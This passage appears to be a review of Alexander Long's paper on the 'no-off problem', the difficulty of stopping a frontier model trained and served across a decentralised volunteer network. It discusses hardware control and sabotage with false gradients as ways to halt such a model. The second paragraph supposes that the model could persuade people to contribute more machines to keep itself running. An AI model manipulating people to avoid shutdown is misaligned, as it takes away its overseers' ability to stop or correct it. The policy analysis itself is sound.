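So far, every large public run has depended on an organisation that could have halted it or at least badly disrupted it. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Alexander Long of Pluralis Research considers what would happen without such an organisation. A few people can cut the power to a data centre, but a model spread over a network keeps running as long as enough participants stay online to hold all its parts. Stopping it requires nearly all of them to leave at about the same time.

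Long expects participants to stay for the money. They would own shares in the model and their earnings would rise with its usefulness, so a highly capable model would be the hardest to abandon. Each departure would also leave an opening for a newcomer. In the worst case, the model itself could persuade people to contribute more machines. Long notes that it would not need to be conscious or have its own goals, only to be able to influence people.

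Verification methods like Verde could help auditors establish how participants trained a model, but they could also make a dangerous training run harder to stop. If a network checks only some contributions and penalises bad ones by taking a deposit, a government could pay to join repeatedly and ruin the run with false gradients. Long sees this as a possible emergency measure. It would work only during training. Nearly perfect verification with low overhead would rule it out, and Long suggests that physically disrupting communications might then be the only option left.

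Kryś and colleagues share the concern. They describe a network in which nodes train and run a model with no obvious point of intervention, and add that models able to act on their own would make this worse. They know of no clear solution, but they give a reason to think that publishing a model's weights does not by itself put the model beyond government control. Running a model for large numbers of people takes specialised hardware, which costs more than most people can afford and is mostly in large data centres, where governments can intervene even after the weights have spread widely.

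That argument gets stronger as models grow. At two bytes per weight, Covenant-72B fits on two data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. A model with a trillion weights would need 25, which would cost about $750,000 at the $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues cite. Controlling hardware could therefore keep a recalled model from serving millions of users, but would not stop a well-funded criminal group from running one copy.

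Volunteers can pool their machines to run a model as well as train it. Long cites Petals, a volunteer network that ran a model with 70 billion weights at up to six tokens per second. That is fast enough for a conversation but slow for working through long tasks or serving many people.

Long concludes that decentralisation would reduce the overall risk from advanced AI. The data and training methods would be public, so users could look for hidden flaws. Companies and countries would have less reason to race one another if they could own a model jointly. If nobody could extract the weights, removing the safeguards would require the agreement of many other participants.

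The last of these benefits depends on the same property that creates the no-off problem. A network that keeps its weights from criminals also keeps them from auditors, unless its designers make an exception. Public training data is only a partial substitute for testing the model. Joint ownership might also fail to restrain anyone if most owners wanted the income more than the safeguards. Long's company hopes to build such networks, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion, though Long calls the no-off problem the networks' most significant long-term risk.
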